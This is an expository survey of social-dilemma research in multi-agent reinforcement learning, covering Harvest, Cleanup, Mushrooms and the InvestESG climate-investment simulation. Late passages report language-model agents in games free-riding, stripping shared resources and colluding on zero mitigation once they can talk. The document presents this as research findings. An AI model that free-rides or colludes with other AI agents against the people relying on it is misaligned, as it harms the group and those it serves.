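An agent in Harvest gets its reward the moment it eats an apple, while the harm comes tens or hundreds of steps later. Taking one of three apples around an empty square lengthens the average wait for a new apple there from 20 steps to 50. Taking the last apple in an area ends growth there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode, and everyone who would have eaten there shares the loss. In Cleanup, an agent that leaves the river can start eating as soon as it reaches the field, while the waste builds up gradually and slows apple growth for the whole group.

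Cleanup episodes begin with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so at first an agent gives up no reward by cleaning. The temptation to defect starts when the first apples appear. The formal definition requires defection to earn the most reward in the short run. This condition holds when starting from a state with apples in the field, but from the opening state every policy earns nothing for a while.

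### Estimating a Schelling diagram

Hughes and colleagues altered the games to create the cooperators and defectors that a Schelling diagram requires. In Harvest, they prevented some agents from picking apples where few were left, which made those agents cooperators. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean, which made them free-riders, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning. They then trained the agents and recorded what each kind earned in groups of different composition. A group with three cooperators and two defectors, for example, gives two points on the diagram. The cooperators' average is the payoff to cooperating when two others cooperate, and the defectors' average is the payoff to defecting when three others cooperate.

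Both games met the conditions for a social dilemma. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues later noted in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) that the Cleanup diagram had shown greed but not fear. An agent did better by free-riding than by cleaning when the others cleaned, but not when nobody else did.

Part of this result follows from how the test forced agents to defect. In Cleanup, the river starts too dirty for apples to grow, so five agents that can't clean will never eat any. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection as long as cleaning produces any apples, and a lone cleaner can hardly do worse than a group that gets nothing. The Cleanup diagram is more informative at the other end, where one free-rider among four cleaners earns more than a fifth cleaner would. Harvest starts with apples on the map, so even a group of defectors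 eats for a while, and the advantage of mutual cooperation there is a real finding.

### Envy, guilt and delayed harm

Ordinary learners failed to cooperate in either game. Hughes and colleagues suggested two obstacles. Agents have to coordinate on a good outcome that each is tempted to abandon, and they have to learn that an action caused a loss many steps later, which reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment.

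Hughes and colleagues tried to overcome both dilemmas by making agents averse to inequality. An agent lost some reward whenever others had recently earned more than it had, which works like envy, or less, which works like guilt. Guilt was more effective in Cleanup, where groups of five guilty agents settled into having two regular cleaners. Envy was more effective in Harvest, where agents could fine another agent 50 units of reward by giving up 1. A single envious agent was enough to deter overharvesting, although the fines used up a large part of the group's reward.

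An agent receives both penalties while it is taking too much, long before the apples run out, so it no longer has to connect its behaviour with a distant loss. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the original failure was partly a learning problem. It doesn't show how much learning contributed, because envy and guilt also change an agent's incentives.

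### How much reward agents have to share

Willis and colleagues measured the conflict of interest by the self-interest level, the largest share s of its own reward that each agent can keep, giving the rest to the others, while cooperation remains the better choice. If agent i earns Rᵢ in an episode, its reward after the exchange is

sRᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

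Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) first defined the level for one-shot games, where finding it takes only a little algebra. Suppose that switching from defection to cooperation costs an agent c and raises the others' rewards by W in total. After the exchange, the switch pays if sc < (1 − s)W/(n − 1), which means

s < W/(W + (n − 1)c).

If c and W depend on what the others do, the least favourable case determines the level. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, a cooperator gives up 1 and the other player gains 3, so the level is 3/4. In the first stag hunt discussed earlier, the least favourable case is a partner who hunts hares. A player who switches to the stag then gives up 1 and the partner gains 2, so the level is 2/3.

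Unlike the price of anarchy, the level doesn't change if every player receives an extra fixed sum. However, equal sharing can make players give away more than they need to in order to align their interests. In a three-player game from the 2023 paper, each cooperator gives up 1 to provide 3 to one particular neighbour. Players can keep only 3/5 of their rewards under equal sharing, but 3/4 if each shares only with the neighbour who can help it.

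### Finding the level by training

Nobody can calculate c and W for Cleanup and Harvest, so Willis and colleagues searched for the level by training agents. They used seven-agent versions of the games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games where the two are called Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Each agent had its own neural network and learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

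Willis and colleagues first trained one agent alone, which gave it a chance to learn how apples grow before it had to deal with rivals. They then added others until there were seven, each keeping all of its own reward. Next, they lowered s in steps and continued training the same agents. This was a demanding test because the agents started with selfish habits. If they still ended up cooperating, cooperation was probably the only stable outcome at that value of s. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and Willis and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times for each game.

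They then averaged the group's total reward over the five runs for each s and took the highest average as the benchmark. Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single control, identified the values of s with significantly lower totals. The estimated self-interest level is the largest s that did not do significantly worse than the benchmark, with a threshold of p = 0.1. These are the results near that point:

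| Share kept (s) | Weight on each co-player's reward, relative to own | Commons Harvest: total reward | p | Clean Up: total reward | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 | 0.01 | – | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 0.01 | 3,646 | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | Benchmark | 4,173 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 0.17 | 4,613 | Benchmark |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 0.27 | 4,289 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | – | – | 4,313 | 0.17 |

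The level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent weighs each co-player's reward at two fifths of its own in Commons Harvest and half of its own in Clean Up. If the formula for one-shot games carries over, then when defection is most tempting, giving up one apple's worth of reward gives the other six agents 2.5 to 3 in total in Commons Harvest and 2 to 2.5 in Clean Up. Cooperation is therefore well worthwhile for the group, but agents choose it only if they care a good deal about each other's rewards.

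The difference between the two games is less certain than the table suggests. Clean Up at s = 0.29 fails the test only because the threshold is 0.1. With the more common threshold of 0.05, both games would have the same level. The games differ more clearly in how much groups lose by sharing too little. At s = 0.33, groups earned 79% of the benchmark in Clean Up but only 55% in Commons Harvest. The five Commons Harvest runs also varied widely at this value, which suggests that some had recovered from overharvesting while others had not.

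### What happened as the groups grew

In the first stage of training on Commons Harvest, total reward was highest with a single agent. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples and rewards collapsed. Willis and colleagues explain that an agent keeps the whole benefit of picking an apple, while its share of the future loss shrinks as the group grows, as in the fish war.

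The single agent, which serves as the sole owner in this comparison, managed the orchard better than any group did, so the collapse wasn't caused by the algorithm being unable to learn restraint. The comparison is imperfect because the map stayed the same size, and seven agents can strip it much faster than one. The laboratory experiment with pairs of students had a similar problem.

Sharing rewards restored the orchard, but the seven agents still performed worse than the single agent. Even though all seven were effectively working for the group's total, each would have earned more if one had done the picking and the other six had done nothing. The benchmark is therefore the best result the learners achieved, which is lower than what a planner could achieve, and a better algorithm might give a different level.

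Clean Up had no collapse. Willis and colleagues scaled the growth of apples and pollution with the number of agents, and total reward rose steadily as the group grew. In a recording of selfish agents, three clean at the start, leave when the first apples appear, and return only when apples stop appearing. After training with shared rewards, one of these agents cleaned full time and ate nothing. At s = 0.25, such an agent receives an eighth of every apple the others eat. If the six others eat equal amounts, the cleaner receives 75% of what each of them eats, and each of them ends up with 87.5%.

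Willis and colleagues also trained groups of seven directly from the single-agent policies, skipping the stages in which selfish habits had formed. Agents that kept all their reward still failed to cooperate, but agents that kept slightly more than the estimated level learned to cooperate, though more slowly. The estimate is therefore the amount of sharing needed to break a selfish habit, and a group that has never formed one may need less. The outcome in Barfuss's model depended on history in a similar way.

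### Externality Mushrooms: a dilemma that wasn't

The third game that Willis and colleagues tested looked like another public goods dilemma. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents can eat mushrooms of four colours:

| Colour | Immediate reward to the eater | Immediate reward to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 3 |
| Orange | None, but it destroys red mushrooms | None |

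By these numbers, a selfish agent should eat red mushrooms even though green and blue ones are better for the group. Yet the group's total reward fell slightly as agents shared more of their rewards. If a conflict of interest had been holding the group back, sharing should have raised the total.

Willis and colleagues confirmed the problem with a Schelling diagram. Their cooperators were agents trained in gradually growing groups, and these agents ate more of the mushrooms that benefit others. Their defectors were new agents trained in groups of five from the start, and they ate almost only red mushrooms. The group's total reward was highest with one defector, which violates their requirement that each additional cooperator raise it. This alone isn't a strong reason to exclude the game, since the definition of Hughes and colleagues allows some defection to be best for the group. More importantly,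 an agent generally earned more by using the cooperative policy.

The reason is that eating a mushroom causes more of the same colour to grow. An agent that eats a green mushroom instead of a red one gets 0.6 less now, but later receives 0.4 each time anyone eats one of the resulting green mushrooms. Suppose that eating one mushroom eventually leads to k more of its colour, and that each of the five agents is equally likely to eat them. Ignoring discounting, a red mushroom is then worth 1 + 0.2k to the agent that eats it, and a green one is worth 0.4 + 0.4k. If k is greater than 3, green is the better choice even for a completely selfish agent.

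PPO missed this when training started with five agents, because the benefit arrives many steps later and through other agents' actions. It found the better policy when the group grew gradually. A green mushroom gives a reward of 2 divided by the number of agents, so an agent alone gets 2 from a green mushroom and 1 from a red one. Agents learned to eat green mushrooms while the benefit was immediate, and kept eating them in larger groups, where the benefit came later.

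Like the short-sighted firms at b = 1.5, the agents that ate red mushrooms failed by their own standard. A researcher who had trained only groups of five would have seen selfish agents reach a poor outcome and could easily have called it a social dilemma. The game's rewards would have seemed to support that conclusion, because selfish behavior does earn more reward in the short run.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) still use a version of this game as a dilemma. Their *SocialJax* suite includes Mushrooms among nine environments whose dilemma structure they say they verified with Schelling diagrams. They measure cooperation in Mushrooms by the number of blue mushrooms eaten. Eating a blue mushroom gives the eater no direct reward, so it is a greater sacrifice than eating a green one. The two classifications don't necessarily contradict each other, because they can concern different policies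 as well as different versions of the game.

### Observing people and instructing language models

Researchers can also draw a Schelling diagram from ordinary play, without forcing or training anyone to cooperate. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had 120 people play Clean Up in groups of five. They counted how many steps each person spent cleaning in each episode, found a natural break in the distribution at 76 steps, and labelled everyone above it a cooperator and everyone below it a defector. These are the average numbers of apples eaten:

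| Others who cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150.0 | 109.6 |
| 4 | 372.2 | 465.5 |

The human players' payoffs, like the trained agents', showed greed but no fear. Free-riding on four cleaners gained a person 93 apples, while cleaning alone among four defectors gained 40. Human defectors could clean, and those who cleaned a little still counted as defectors, so the result doesn't come from a rule that left defectors with nothing. But people chose their own behaviour, so the cooperators may also have differed from the defectors in skill or in the groups they played in.

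Hughes, Zhu and colleagues offer a second test that avoids labels. Within a group, a person who cleaned for one step more than average ate 0.97 fewer apples than average. Comparing groups, one more step of cleaning per person went with 3.69 more apples per person. They take the opposite signs as evidence of a dilemma, but neither number is what a person gains by cleaning more. If one of five people cleans for an extra step, the group's average rises by 0.2 and that person's lead over the average rises by 0.8. Treating both relationships as causal, the person's own apples change by

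0.2 × 3.69 − 0.8 × 0.97 = −0.04.

This is almost zero, and the confidence intervals include both positive and negative values. Based on the table, this is probably because an agent that cleans gets more apples when few others clean and fewer when most do, and a single straight line averages the two effects.

The experiment also varied whether players could recognise each other and see how much each had cleaned. When they could, groups cleaned more, took turns at the river and earned 1,227 points on average, compared with 982 when players were anonymous. The river and apples worked the same way in both conditions. A diagram that sorts people into cooperators and defectors leaves out such responses to others' past actions, just as the Markov equilibrium of the fish war leaves out punishment.

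With language models, a tester can assign the roles in the prompt. In OpenSocialJax, published in October 2026, Guo and colleagues played all five agents with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and varied one item in the prompt. Cooperators were told that they cared about the whole group and would give up some of their own apples to help it. Defectors were told that they cared only about their own score, but they were still allowed to clean. In OpenHarvest, defectors earned more than cooperators no matter how many of the others cooperated, so both fear and greed were present. In OpenCleanup, only greed was present, as in the earlier studies of people and trained agents.

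This method needs no training and doesn't restrict what either role can do. But it is quite loose, because the label describes the agent's instruction rather than its behavior. Each game also has tens of millions of possible sets of hidden rules, such as which tools remove which kind of waste. Guo and colleagues ran each mix of roles three times, with different hidden rules each time, and averaged the results. The definition of a dilemma applies to one fixed set of rules, so the average doesn't show that every version of a game is a dilemma.

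When Guo and colleagues left out the roles and told agents only how they scored, OpenCleanup clearly showed the temptation to eat apples without cleaning. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples and cleaned nothing, while a teammate cleared 49 squares of waste and ate none. In OpenHarvest, every team of five identical models ate the last apple before the trial ended. The agents had been told in their prompts that a patch eaten bare would produce nothing more, so they didn't have to discover the delayed harm by trial and error, as PPO agents do.

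Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive longest, but only up to the second of five trials. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents, which were all copies of the same model, concluded that holding back was pointless because the others would strip the patches anyway. Either a conflict of interest or a failure to coordinate can explain this, but ignorance of how apples grow can't.

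### When agents differ

All these diagrams average over agents that have the same abilities and receive the same rewards. When agents are unequal, an average can hide which of them have a reason to defect. Suppose that one of the five firms is large, and that each unit it spends spares it a loss of 1.3 next period, while a unit spent by any of the four small firms spares that firm a loss of 0.3. The average is still 0.5, so with δ = 0.9 an average firm still loses 0.55 by spending. But the large firm gains 0.17 and will spend out of self-interest, while a small firm loses 0.73. The self-interest level falls from 0.45 to 0.40 because the small firms now have less private incentive to spend.

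Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, therefore draw separate curves for each type of agent. In one version of Harvest, five of ten agents earn 0.5 per apple and the other five earn 1.5. In another, half the agents have a wider beam for temporarily removing rivals. They also alter Coins, a two-agent game in which each agent can take the other's coins. In all four unequal versions, both types earned more by defecting than by cooperating.

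Their experiments also show a weakness of inequity aversion. Low-reward agents in Harvest earn less even when all agents behave the same way, so they constantly incur the envy penalty. In training, they stopped moving and left the apples to the high-reward agents. Under a related method that rewards agents for earning similar amounts, the low-reward agents aimed their beams at the high-reward ones, which reduced the gap. Demir and colleagues obtained more cooperation by measuring each agent's rewards against its own range before comparing agents, and by giving more influential agents a stronger social motive.

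However, their test for a dilemma in Harvest combines two kinds of restraint, because the cooperators could neither pick apples in sparse areas nor use the beam. If defectors earn more, the diagram can't show whether they gain by overharvesting or by removing rivals.

### How the choice of policies can mislead

Hughes and colleagues wrote that their diagrams "prove that our environments are indeed social dilemmas". This is correct under their definition, which requires only that two suitable sets of policies exist. The diagrams don't prove that the agents face a conflict in any wider sense, because the tester supplies both sets and neither has to be the best an agent could do.

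Badly trained cooperators can make a game look like a dilemma when it isn't one. Take the original five equal firms at b = 1.5, where each gains 0.35 by spending, whatever the others do. Suppose the firms trained to cooperate spend 1 on protection but also waste 0.5. Defecting then pays 0.15 more than cooperating in every row of the diagram, while mutual cooperation still pays each firm 5.25 and mutual defection pays 0. The diagram meets every condition for a dilemma, although a firm would earn more by spending on protection without the waste than by defecting. Badly trained defectors can also hide a real dilemma. At b = 0.5, a defector that wastes 0.6 earns less than a cooperator.

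The choice also affects how serious a dilemma appears. In the 2018 version of Cleanup, defectors couldn't clean. For Clean Up, Willis and colleagues took their defectors from a run in which each agent kept all of its reward, and their cooperators from a run at the self-interest level. Both kinds cleaned the river, but the cooperators started at a lower level of pollution. This method represents selfish agents more realistically and makes the difference between cooperation and defection smaller.

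A stronger test, which would also suit the climate club in RICE-N, is to freeze the policies of all but one of a group of trained cooperators and retrain that one on its own reward without restrictions. If it learns to earn more at the others' expense, it has an incentive to exploit the group. If it earns more and the others lose nothing, its original policy was poor. Finding a profitable deviation shows that the cooperative policies were not an equilibrium, even if the algorithm is imperfect, but finding none is weaker evidence that they were, because the algorithm may have missed one, as PPO missed the green mushrooms.

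## InvestESG: a simulated economy under climate risk

*InvestESG* (Hou, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies a real policy proposal, whereas Cleanup and Harvest don't represent any particular industry or policy. It uses the same tools, Schelling diagrams and agents trained with PPO. The US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted listed companies to disclose their climate risks, their emissions and their efforts to reduce them. Investors could then compare companies by ESG score, a rating of environmental, social and governance performance. The proposal drew more than 15,000 comments, and the commission delayed it indefinitely. Hou and colleagues wanted to know whether disclosure would lead profit-seeking companies to spend more on reducing emissions.

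The simulation has five companies with $10 trillion each and three investors with $16 trillion each, for a total of $98 trillion. It runs for 100 years, from 2021 to 2120. The companies compete for the investors' money but don't negotiate, unlike the regions in RICE-N.

### One year in order

At the start of each year, investors take back what they put into companies the year before. Each investor then picks any set of companies and splits all its money equally among them, or picks none and holds cash. If all three investors invest in all five companies, each company begins the first year with 10 + 48/5 = $19.6 trillion.

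Each company next decides what share u of this capital to spend on mitigation. The spending of all companies adds to a running total U, which determines the yearly probability of three kinds of climate event: extreme heat, heavy rain and drought. For event e in year t, the probability is

P₀ₑ + μₑt/(1 + λₑU),

where P₀ₑ is the probability at the start, μₑ is the yearly increase if nobody mitigates, and λₑ is the mitigation effectiveness. Mitigation slows the increase but can't bring the risk below its starting level, and its returns diminish. Spending that brings λU to 1 halves the increase, and reducing the increase to a quarter takes three times as much.

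The simulation then draws the three events independently, so the number of events in a year, X, lies between 0 and 3. An event hits every company at once and costs each a share L of its capital. A company that had capital K after the investors made their choices ends the year with

(1 − u)(1 + g)(1 − XL)K,

where g is the growth rate. With g at its default of 10%, a company with $19.6 trillion that spends nothing ends a year without events with $21.56 trillion. If it spends 0.5% on mitigation, it ends with $21.45 trillion. It has given up about $0.11 trillion, while the lower risk benefits all five companies from that year on.

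A company's reward is its profit in dollars. It earns that profit on all the capital it holds, so attracting investors raises its reward even if its rate of return stays the same. An investor's reward is the rate of return on its portfolio plus w times the portfolio's average ESG score, where w is how much that investor cares about ESG. By default, a company's score is the share of its capital it spent on mitigation that year. Investors with a high w can therefore give companies a private reason to mitigate.

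### Data and assumptions

Hou and colleagues took some of the simulation's numbers from outside estimates, many of them from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and chose the rest themselves:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total starting wealth | $98 trillion | Comparable to the value of the world's stock markets |
| Chance of heat, heavy rain and drought at the start | 28%, 13%, 17% | IPCC estimates |
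| The same chances in year 80 without mitigation | 94%, 27%, 41% | The IPCC's 4 °C scenario |
| Growth before climate losses | 10% a year | Average return of the S&P 500 over the past century |
| Mitigation effectiveness | $2.3 trillion a year leads to the risks of the 1.5 °C scenario by 2100 | IPCC cost estimate, fitted to an assumed formula |
| Division of wealth between companies and investors | About half each | Assumption |
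| Path of risk without mitigation | The same increase every year | Assumption |
| Loss per event | The same for all three kinds of event, with no value given | Assumption |

The probability of at least one of the three events occurring in a year is 48% at the start and 97% by year 80. This measure, which Hou and colleagues call climate risk, doubles, but the expected number of events nearly triples, from 0.58 to 1.62 a year. The expected number is a better guide to the damage because companies pay for each event separately. Without mitigation, the straight-line path also takes the probability of extreme heat past 100% from year 88 on, so extreme heat is certain in each of the last thirteen years.

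The growth rate strongly affects the cost of mitigation relative to wealth. Without climate losses, growth of 10% a year would multiply capital almost 14,000 times in a century. Because mitigation effectiveness is defined per dollar, the same protection takes a smaller share of capital as the economy grows. For example, $2.3 trillion is 2.3% of all wealth in the first year but 0.23% once wealth has grown tenfold.

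The missing value for L is a more serious gap, because L directly determines whether mitigation is worth its cost. The printed formula for total wealth at the end of the century, one of the two main measures of success, also counts invested money twice, because it adds investors' holdings to company capital that already includes them. Duque and colleagues avoid this by adding only the investors' cash.

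### The original test for a dilemma

To draw Schelling diagrams, Hou and colleagues defined cooperation as spending 0.5% of capital on mitigation every year. They chose this figure with real companies in mind, such as the clothing company Patagonia, which puts about 0.3% of its valuation into climate initiatives each year. In the first year, 0.5% of the economy's total capital is $0.49 trillion, about a fifth of the $2.3 trillion used in the calibration. Defectors spent nothing, except in two versions that offered them another use for their money.

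These are the results, where an "ESG investor" cares about nothing but ESG scores:

| ESG investors | What a defector does | What pays a company best |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | Spends nothing | Defecting, however many others mitigate |
| Two of three | Spends nothing | Mitigating if few others do |
| All three | Spends nothing | Mitigating, however many others do |
| All three | Spends 0.5% on resilience | Mitigating, but defecting is slightly more attractive than before |
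| All three | Spends 0.3% on greenwashing | Defecting |

With three profit-seeking investors, a company always earned more by defecting than by mitigating, but the companies' average payoff rose as more of them mitigated. Hou and colleagues concluded that InvestESG was a social dilemma.

If two companies face the same events and attract the same investment, the one that spends 0.5% of its capital on mitigation every year ends the century with 39% less capital. If each event costs 10% of capital, mitigation has to prevent about one event every twenty years to pay for itself. Without mitigation, the rise in risk adds an average of about 0.65 events a year over the century, or 13 every twenty years. The five companies gain as a group if their combined spending prevents at least one of those 13, but each has a reason to defect if its own spending prevents less than one.

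ESG investors change the result by investing in companies that mitigate. When all three investors are ESG investors, a company that joins four mitigators gets a fifth of their $48 trillion, while one that stays out gets nothing. When only two are ESG investors, a lone mitigator attracts their combined $32 trillion, but five mitigators split it and get $6.4 trillion each. A company that stops mitigating at that point could attract the third investor's entire $16 trillion by offering the highest return. Hou and colleagues therefore expected the market to split, with some companies mitigating to attract ESG investors and others free-riding.

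Resilience spending lowers L only for the company that pays for it. Greenwashing raises a company's ESG score without reducing climate risk. In the diagram, a dollar of greenwashing adds twice as much to the score as a dollar of mitigation, so a company that spends 0.3% on greenwashing scores 0.6%. It outscores a company that spends 0.5% on mitigation, and it keeps more of its capital. The investors' money then goes to the greenwashers, and the dilemma returns.

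### What trained agents did

Hou and colleagues then gave each company and investor its own neural network and trained them all with PPO for 30,000 episodes. They repeated each experiment three times. In the main experiments, companies could spend only on mitigation.

Disclosing ESG scores made little difference to final climate risk when investors cared only about returns. This is expected, since the scores then have no effect on anyone's reward.

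When investors did care about the scores, mitigation rose at each step as w went from 0.5 to 1 to 10, and final risk fell. The result at the lower values is surprising, because a company that spends 0.5% on mitigation offers an investor a score of 0.005 but reduces that year's return by about 0.0055. An investor choosing between two otherwise identical companies should therefore prefer the one that mitigates only if w is above about 1.1, or slightly less in a year with climate events. At w = 0.5 investors should still prefer the company that doesn't mitigate, and at w = 1 they should be almost indifferent. The results in an earlier workshop paper by Hou, Yuan and Jaques fit this arithmetic better, since only w = 10 increased mitigation and the lower values gave results similar to those with profit-seeking investors. With three runs per setting, the later paper's increase at w = 0.5 could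 be due to chance or to how the agents learned.

In a market with one profit-seeking investor and two ESG investors (w = 10), one company became the main mitigator and attracted the ESG investors, while the others put profit first. Hou and colleagues had expected this split from the diagram.

Two other experiments help explain why companies mitigated so little without ESG investors. When companies could also pay for resilience, they spent far more on it than on mitigation. Both bring benefits over many years, but a company keeps the whole benefit of resilience. The agents could evidently learn to accept a cost now for a later gain, which suggests that short-sightedness wasn't the only reason they mitigated so little. The comparison is not exact, because a dollar of resilience may also prevent more damage than a dollar of mitigation.

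The second experiment gave agents information about the climate. By default, they see each other's finances and ESG scores but not the probability of climate events. When Hou and colleagues showed them the probabilities and past events, final risk fell. With five companies and no investors, it fell to about 0.7, and the lowest possible value is 0.48. The information didn't change the reward for any outcome, so free-riding can't fully explain the earlier lack of mitigation. The companies had been skipping some mitigation spending that was in their own interest. This is consistent with the diagram in which defecting always earned the most, because cooperators there had to spend 0.5% every year, while a company that can see the risk can choose when to spend.

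Other results are consistent with free-riding. Hou and colleagues started half of the companies with mitigation spending of 0.5% to 1% of capital, based on what large companies spend, but training brought total mitigation back to near its usual level. Final risk also rose when they divided the same starting wealth among more companies. They explain that a smaller company has to spend a larger share of its capital to achieve the same effect. It also receives a smaller share of the benefit, as in the fish war.

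### Why the learners gave up greenwashing

From the diagram, Hou and colleagues expected companies to choose greenwashing over mitigation. They first checked that greenwashing could work by fixing one company's policy as mitigation and another's as greenwashing. The greenwashing company got the higher ESG score, and the investors who cared about ESG invested in it.

Companies that were free to learn, however, soon gave up greenwashing. Hou and colleagues set w to 1 for all investors and made a dollar of greenwashing count 2, 10 or 20 times as much as a dollar of mitigation. In every case, companies tried both equally at first, then kept only mitigation. Final risk was about the same as when greenwashing wasn't possible.

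Hou and colleagues think the order in which the agents learned explains this. Early in training, investors have not yet discovered that ESG scores affect their reward, so a higher score brings a company no extra money, and greenwashing only costs it money. Mitigation doesn't attract investors yet either, but it reduces climate losses, so companies have some reason to continue it. By the time investors respond to scores, the companies have stopped greenwashing.

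If this is right, the companies probably did not reach an equilibrium. At a factor of 20, a company that spends 0.1% of its capital on greenwashing raises its score by 0.02 and lowers its return by only about 0.001. Investors with w = 1 should strongly prefer that company, so any one company would gain by switching to greenwashing once the investors had learned to use the scores. PPO also missed a better policy with the green mushrooms. Retraining one company against frozen investors and rivals, with enough exploration to try greenwashing again, would show whether it gains by switching.

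Hou and colleagues see a parallel with real markets, where companies may give up greenwashing if investors are slow to react. They also cite research finding that disclosure rules encourage mitigation overall, despite some greenwashing. But a real company doesn't need to learn by trial and error that a better rating attracts money, so the experiment is weak evidence that greenwashing is harmless. The result also depends on the settings. When the loss from each event was random, companies greenwashed more to attract investment quickly.

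### The same random draws in every episode

During training, Hou and colleagues used a fixed random seed for climate events, so every episode repeated the same sequence of random numbers. Whether an event occurred still depended on how much the companies had mitigated. Suppose the number drawn for heat in year 50 is 0.60. Without mitigation, the probability of extreme heat that year is 69%, so the event happens in every episode. If the companies bring the probability below 60%, it never happens.

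Hou and colleagues give three reasons for fixing the seed. Real companies, unlike agents that start from nothing, already have a basic understanding of the trade-offs and can anticipate risks, so a more predictable environment may represent them better. The aim was also to train agents efficiently to grasp the strategic trade-offs, not to find policies that work under every possible sequence of disasters. Finally, classic models such as DICE and RICE are largely deterministic too. The published code lets users turn off the fixed seed.

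For these reasons, a fixed seed makes sense for speeding up training, but it may also change the incentives. If events are drawn anew in every episode, a little more mitigation makes each one slightly less likely. With fixed draws, the same increase either prevents a particular event or has no effect on it, and agents can learn over thousands of episodes how much mitigation is enough. As in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, knowing this threshold could make cooperation easier than under real uncertainty. Duque and colleagues later trained agents with random events and found no dilemma at the default settings.

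### Language models and people in the same game

*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) replaced the trained agents with language models and compared the models with people. The game had three companies and five investors and lasted ten rounds, each representing a decade. Two OpenAI models from April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, played the companies and investors. In each round, they received a description of the economy, made a decision, and wrote themselves a short note for later.

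The study had three points of comparison. The first was companies and investors trained separately with PPO. The second was a social planner, a single trained agent that controlled all the companies' capital and had no investors to attract. The third was three people who played as the companies once, without communicating.

Both language models spent far more on mitigation than the trained companies, and more than the planner. The study calls this over-cooperation and tests two explanations. One is that the models were bad at the arithmetic. To test this, the experimenters gave them a table of the costs and benefits of different spending levels. In a sample table, spending 1% of capital costs a company $0.17 trillion and prevents $0.010 trillion of losses, and spending 20% costs $3.34 trillion and prevents $0.178 trillion. With the table, both models spent less, though still more than the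 planner.

The table counts only the losses that mitigation prevents in one decade, although mitigation continues to reduce risk for the rest of the century. Every option therefore appears to lose about 94 cents or more of each dollar. Even a model that calculated perfectly would spend less if it trusted the table, so the lower spending doesn't show that poor arithmetic was the problem.

The other explanation is that the models had learned pro-climate values in training. When the experimenters removed all climate language and called mitigation "Option1", the models again spent less, but still more than the planner. However, the neutral prompt also removed each model's role as Chief Sustainability Officer, responsible for ESG investment. Some of the drop in spending could come from losing this role, which would encourage mitigation whatever the model's values.

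The three people also spent more than the planner and were closer to the language models than to the trained companies. The study describes this as preliminary, and a single game with three players can't establish how people usually behave. The experimenters also copied the investments from a completed language-model game instead of recruiting people to play the investors. In each round, the company with the highest ESG score received what the top-scoring company had received in the same round of that game, and so on down the ranking. The people and the language models therefore faced similar investors, while the trained companies faced trained ones, and this difference alone could make the people's choices look more like those of the language models.

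It is also doubtful that companies are cooperating when they spend more on mitigation than the planner does. Mitigation beyond the planner's level costs the companies as a group more than it saves them. But a company may gain from it if a higher ESG score attracts investment away from its rivals, an incentive the planner doesn't have.

Two further experiments support this interpretation. When the companies could talk before deciding, their mitigation fell sharply and came closer to the planner's level. They spent over half their dialogue building alliances, and one proposed "0% mitigation investment", partly to remove the risk of moving first. The study calls some of this collusion. If the companies had been bidding against each other for investment, an agreement to stop would have saved them all money.

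In the other experiment, ten investors had different motives, in proportions taken from a survey of more than 2,000 customers of the investment company Vanguard. In the survey, 48% saw no reason to invest in ESG and 24% had ethical reasons to. The simulated investors who saw no reason to invest in ESG chose portfolios with significantly lower ESG scores than the rest. With about half of the investors uninterested in ESG, the companies had less to gain from a high score and spent less on mitigation. Companies played by GPT-4.1 spent even less than the trained ones.

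## At what parameter values InvestESG becomes a dilemma

When Duque and colleagues trained agents on InvestESG with new climate events in every episode, the dilemma that Hou and colleagues had found seemed to disappear. At the default settings, total wealth and total mitigation were almost the same whether investors ignored ESG scores or cared about little else (w = 10). The estimated price of anarchy was close to 1.

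Duque and colleagues also tested the policy that had represented cooperation in the diagrams. When companies spent 0.5% of their capital on mitigation every year, total wealth ended at about 3,500, presumably in trillions of dollars. Selfish agents trained with PPO reached about 4,000. Duque and colleagues point out that a policy that leaves the group poorer than selfish learning is a poor standard of cooperation. But the comparison doesn't rule out a dilemma, because the definition of Hughes and colleagues compares universal cooperation with universal defection. The selfish learners weren't defectors in that sense, since they were free to mitigate whenever it paid.

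The lack of response to ESG incentives is harder to interpret. Duque and colleagues argue that a reward for helping the group should change behaviour in a social dilemma, but a large enough reward should change behaviour in any game. At w = 10, a company that spends 0.5% on mitigation adds 0.05 to an investor's reward and lowers the investor's return by only about 0.0055. Investors should favour that company, and companies should compete for their investment, however little the spending does for the climate. Agents that don't respond have probably failed to learn something, in which case similar outcomes can't show that there was nothing to gain from cooperating. The estimated price of anarchy has the same weakness, because it compares learners with other learners instead of with a planner.

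### Three zones

Duque and colleagues then asked which parameter values make a simplified InvestESG a dilemma. They assume that investors never move their money, that each investor backs a single company, and that no company has mitigated before. A company's capital then changes only through growth, climate losses and its own spending. These assumptions remove competition for investors, which can reward or punish mitigation in the full game.

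The proof uses the private and social marginal gradients. The social gradient is always larger because it also counts the benefit to the other companies, which pay nothing for it. Duque and colleagues show by induction that this also holds for the effect of one year's spending on wealth in any later year.

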